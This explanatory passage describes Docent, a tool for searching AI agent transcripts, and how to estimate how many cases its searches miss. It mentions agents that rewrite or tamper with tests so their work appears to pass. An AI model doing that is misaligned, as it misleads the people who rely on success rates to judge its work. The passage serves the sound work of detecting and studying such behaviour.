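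Docent, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, is a tool for studying agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. A transcript records these steps. An analyst can't tell from a success rate whether an agent fixed a bug or rewrote the tests so that they passed, but she usually can from the transcript. There may be hundreds of long transcripts, so she asks a question in ordinary words, and a language model searches them for relevant passages and groups similar findings. She then reads the passages and judges them herself.

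The public evidence for both viewers is mainly examples of what people have found with them, and these examples have the same limits as the case studies of earlier tools. Researchers could test Docent by planting known cases of cheating in a set of transcripts and giving the viewer to only half of the analysts.

An analyst can also check a search herself, but to estimate how many cases it missed, she has to read some of the transcripts it didn't return. In an invented example, she searches 500 transcripts for agents that tampered with the tests. The search returns 40, and she confirms 30 of them. She then reads 50 of the other 460 at random and finds two more cases. That rate suggests the search missed about 18 cases in all, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 63. The search may have found nearly every case or only a third of them.
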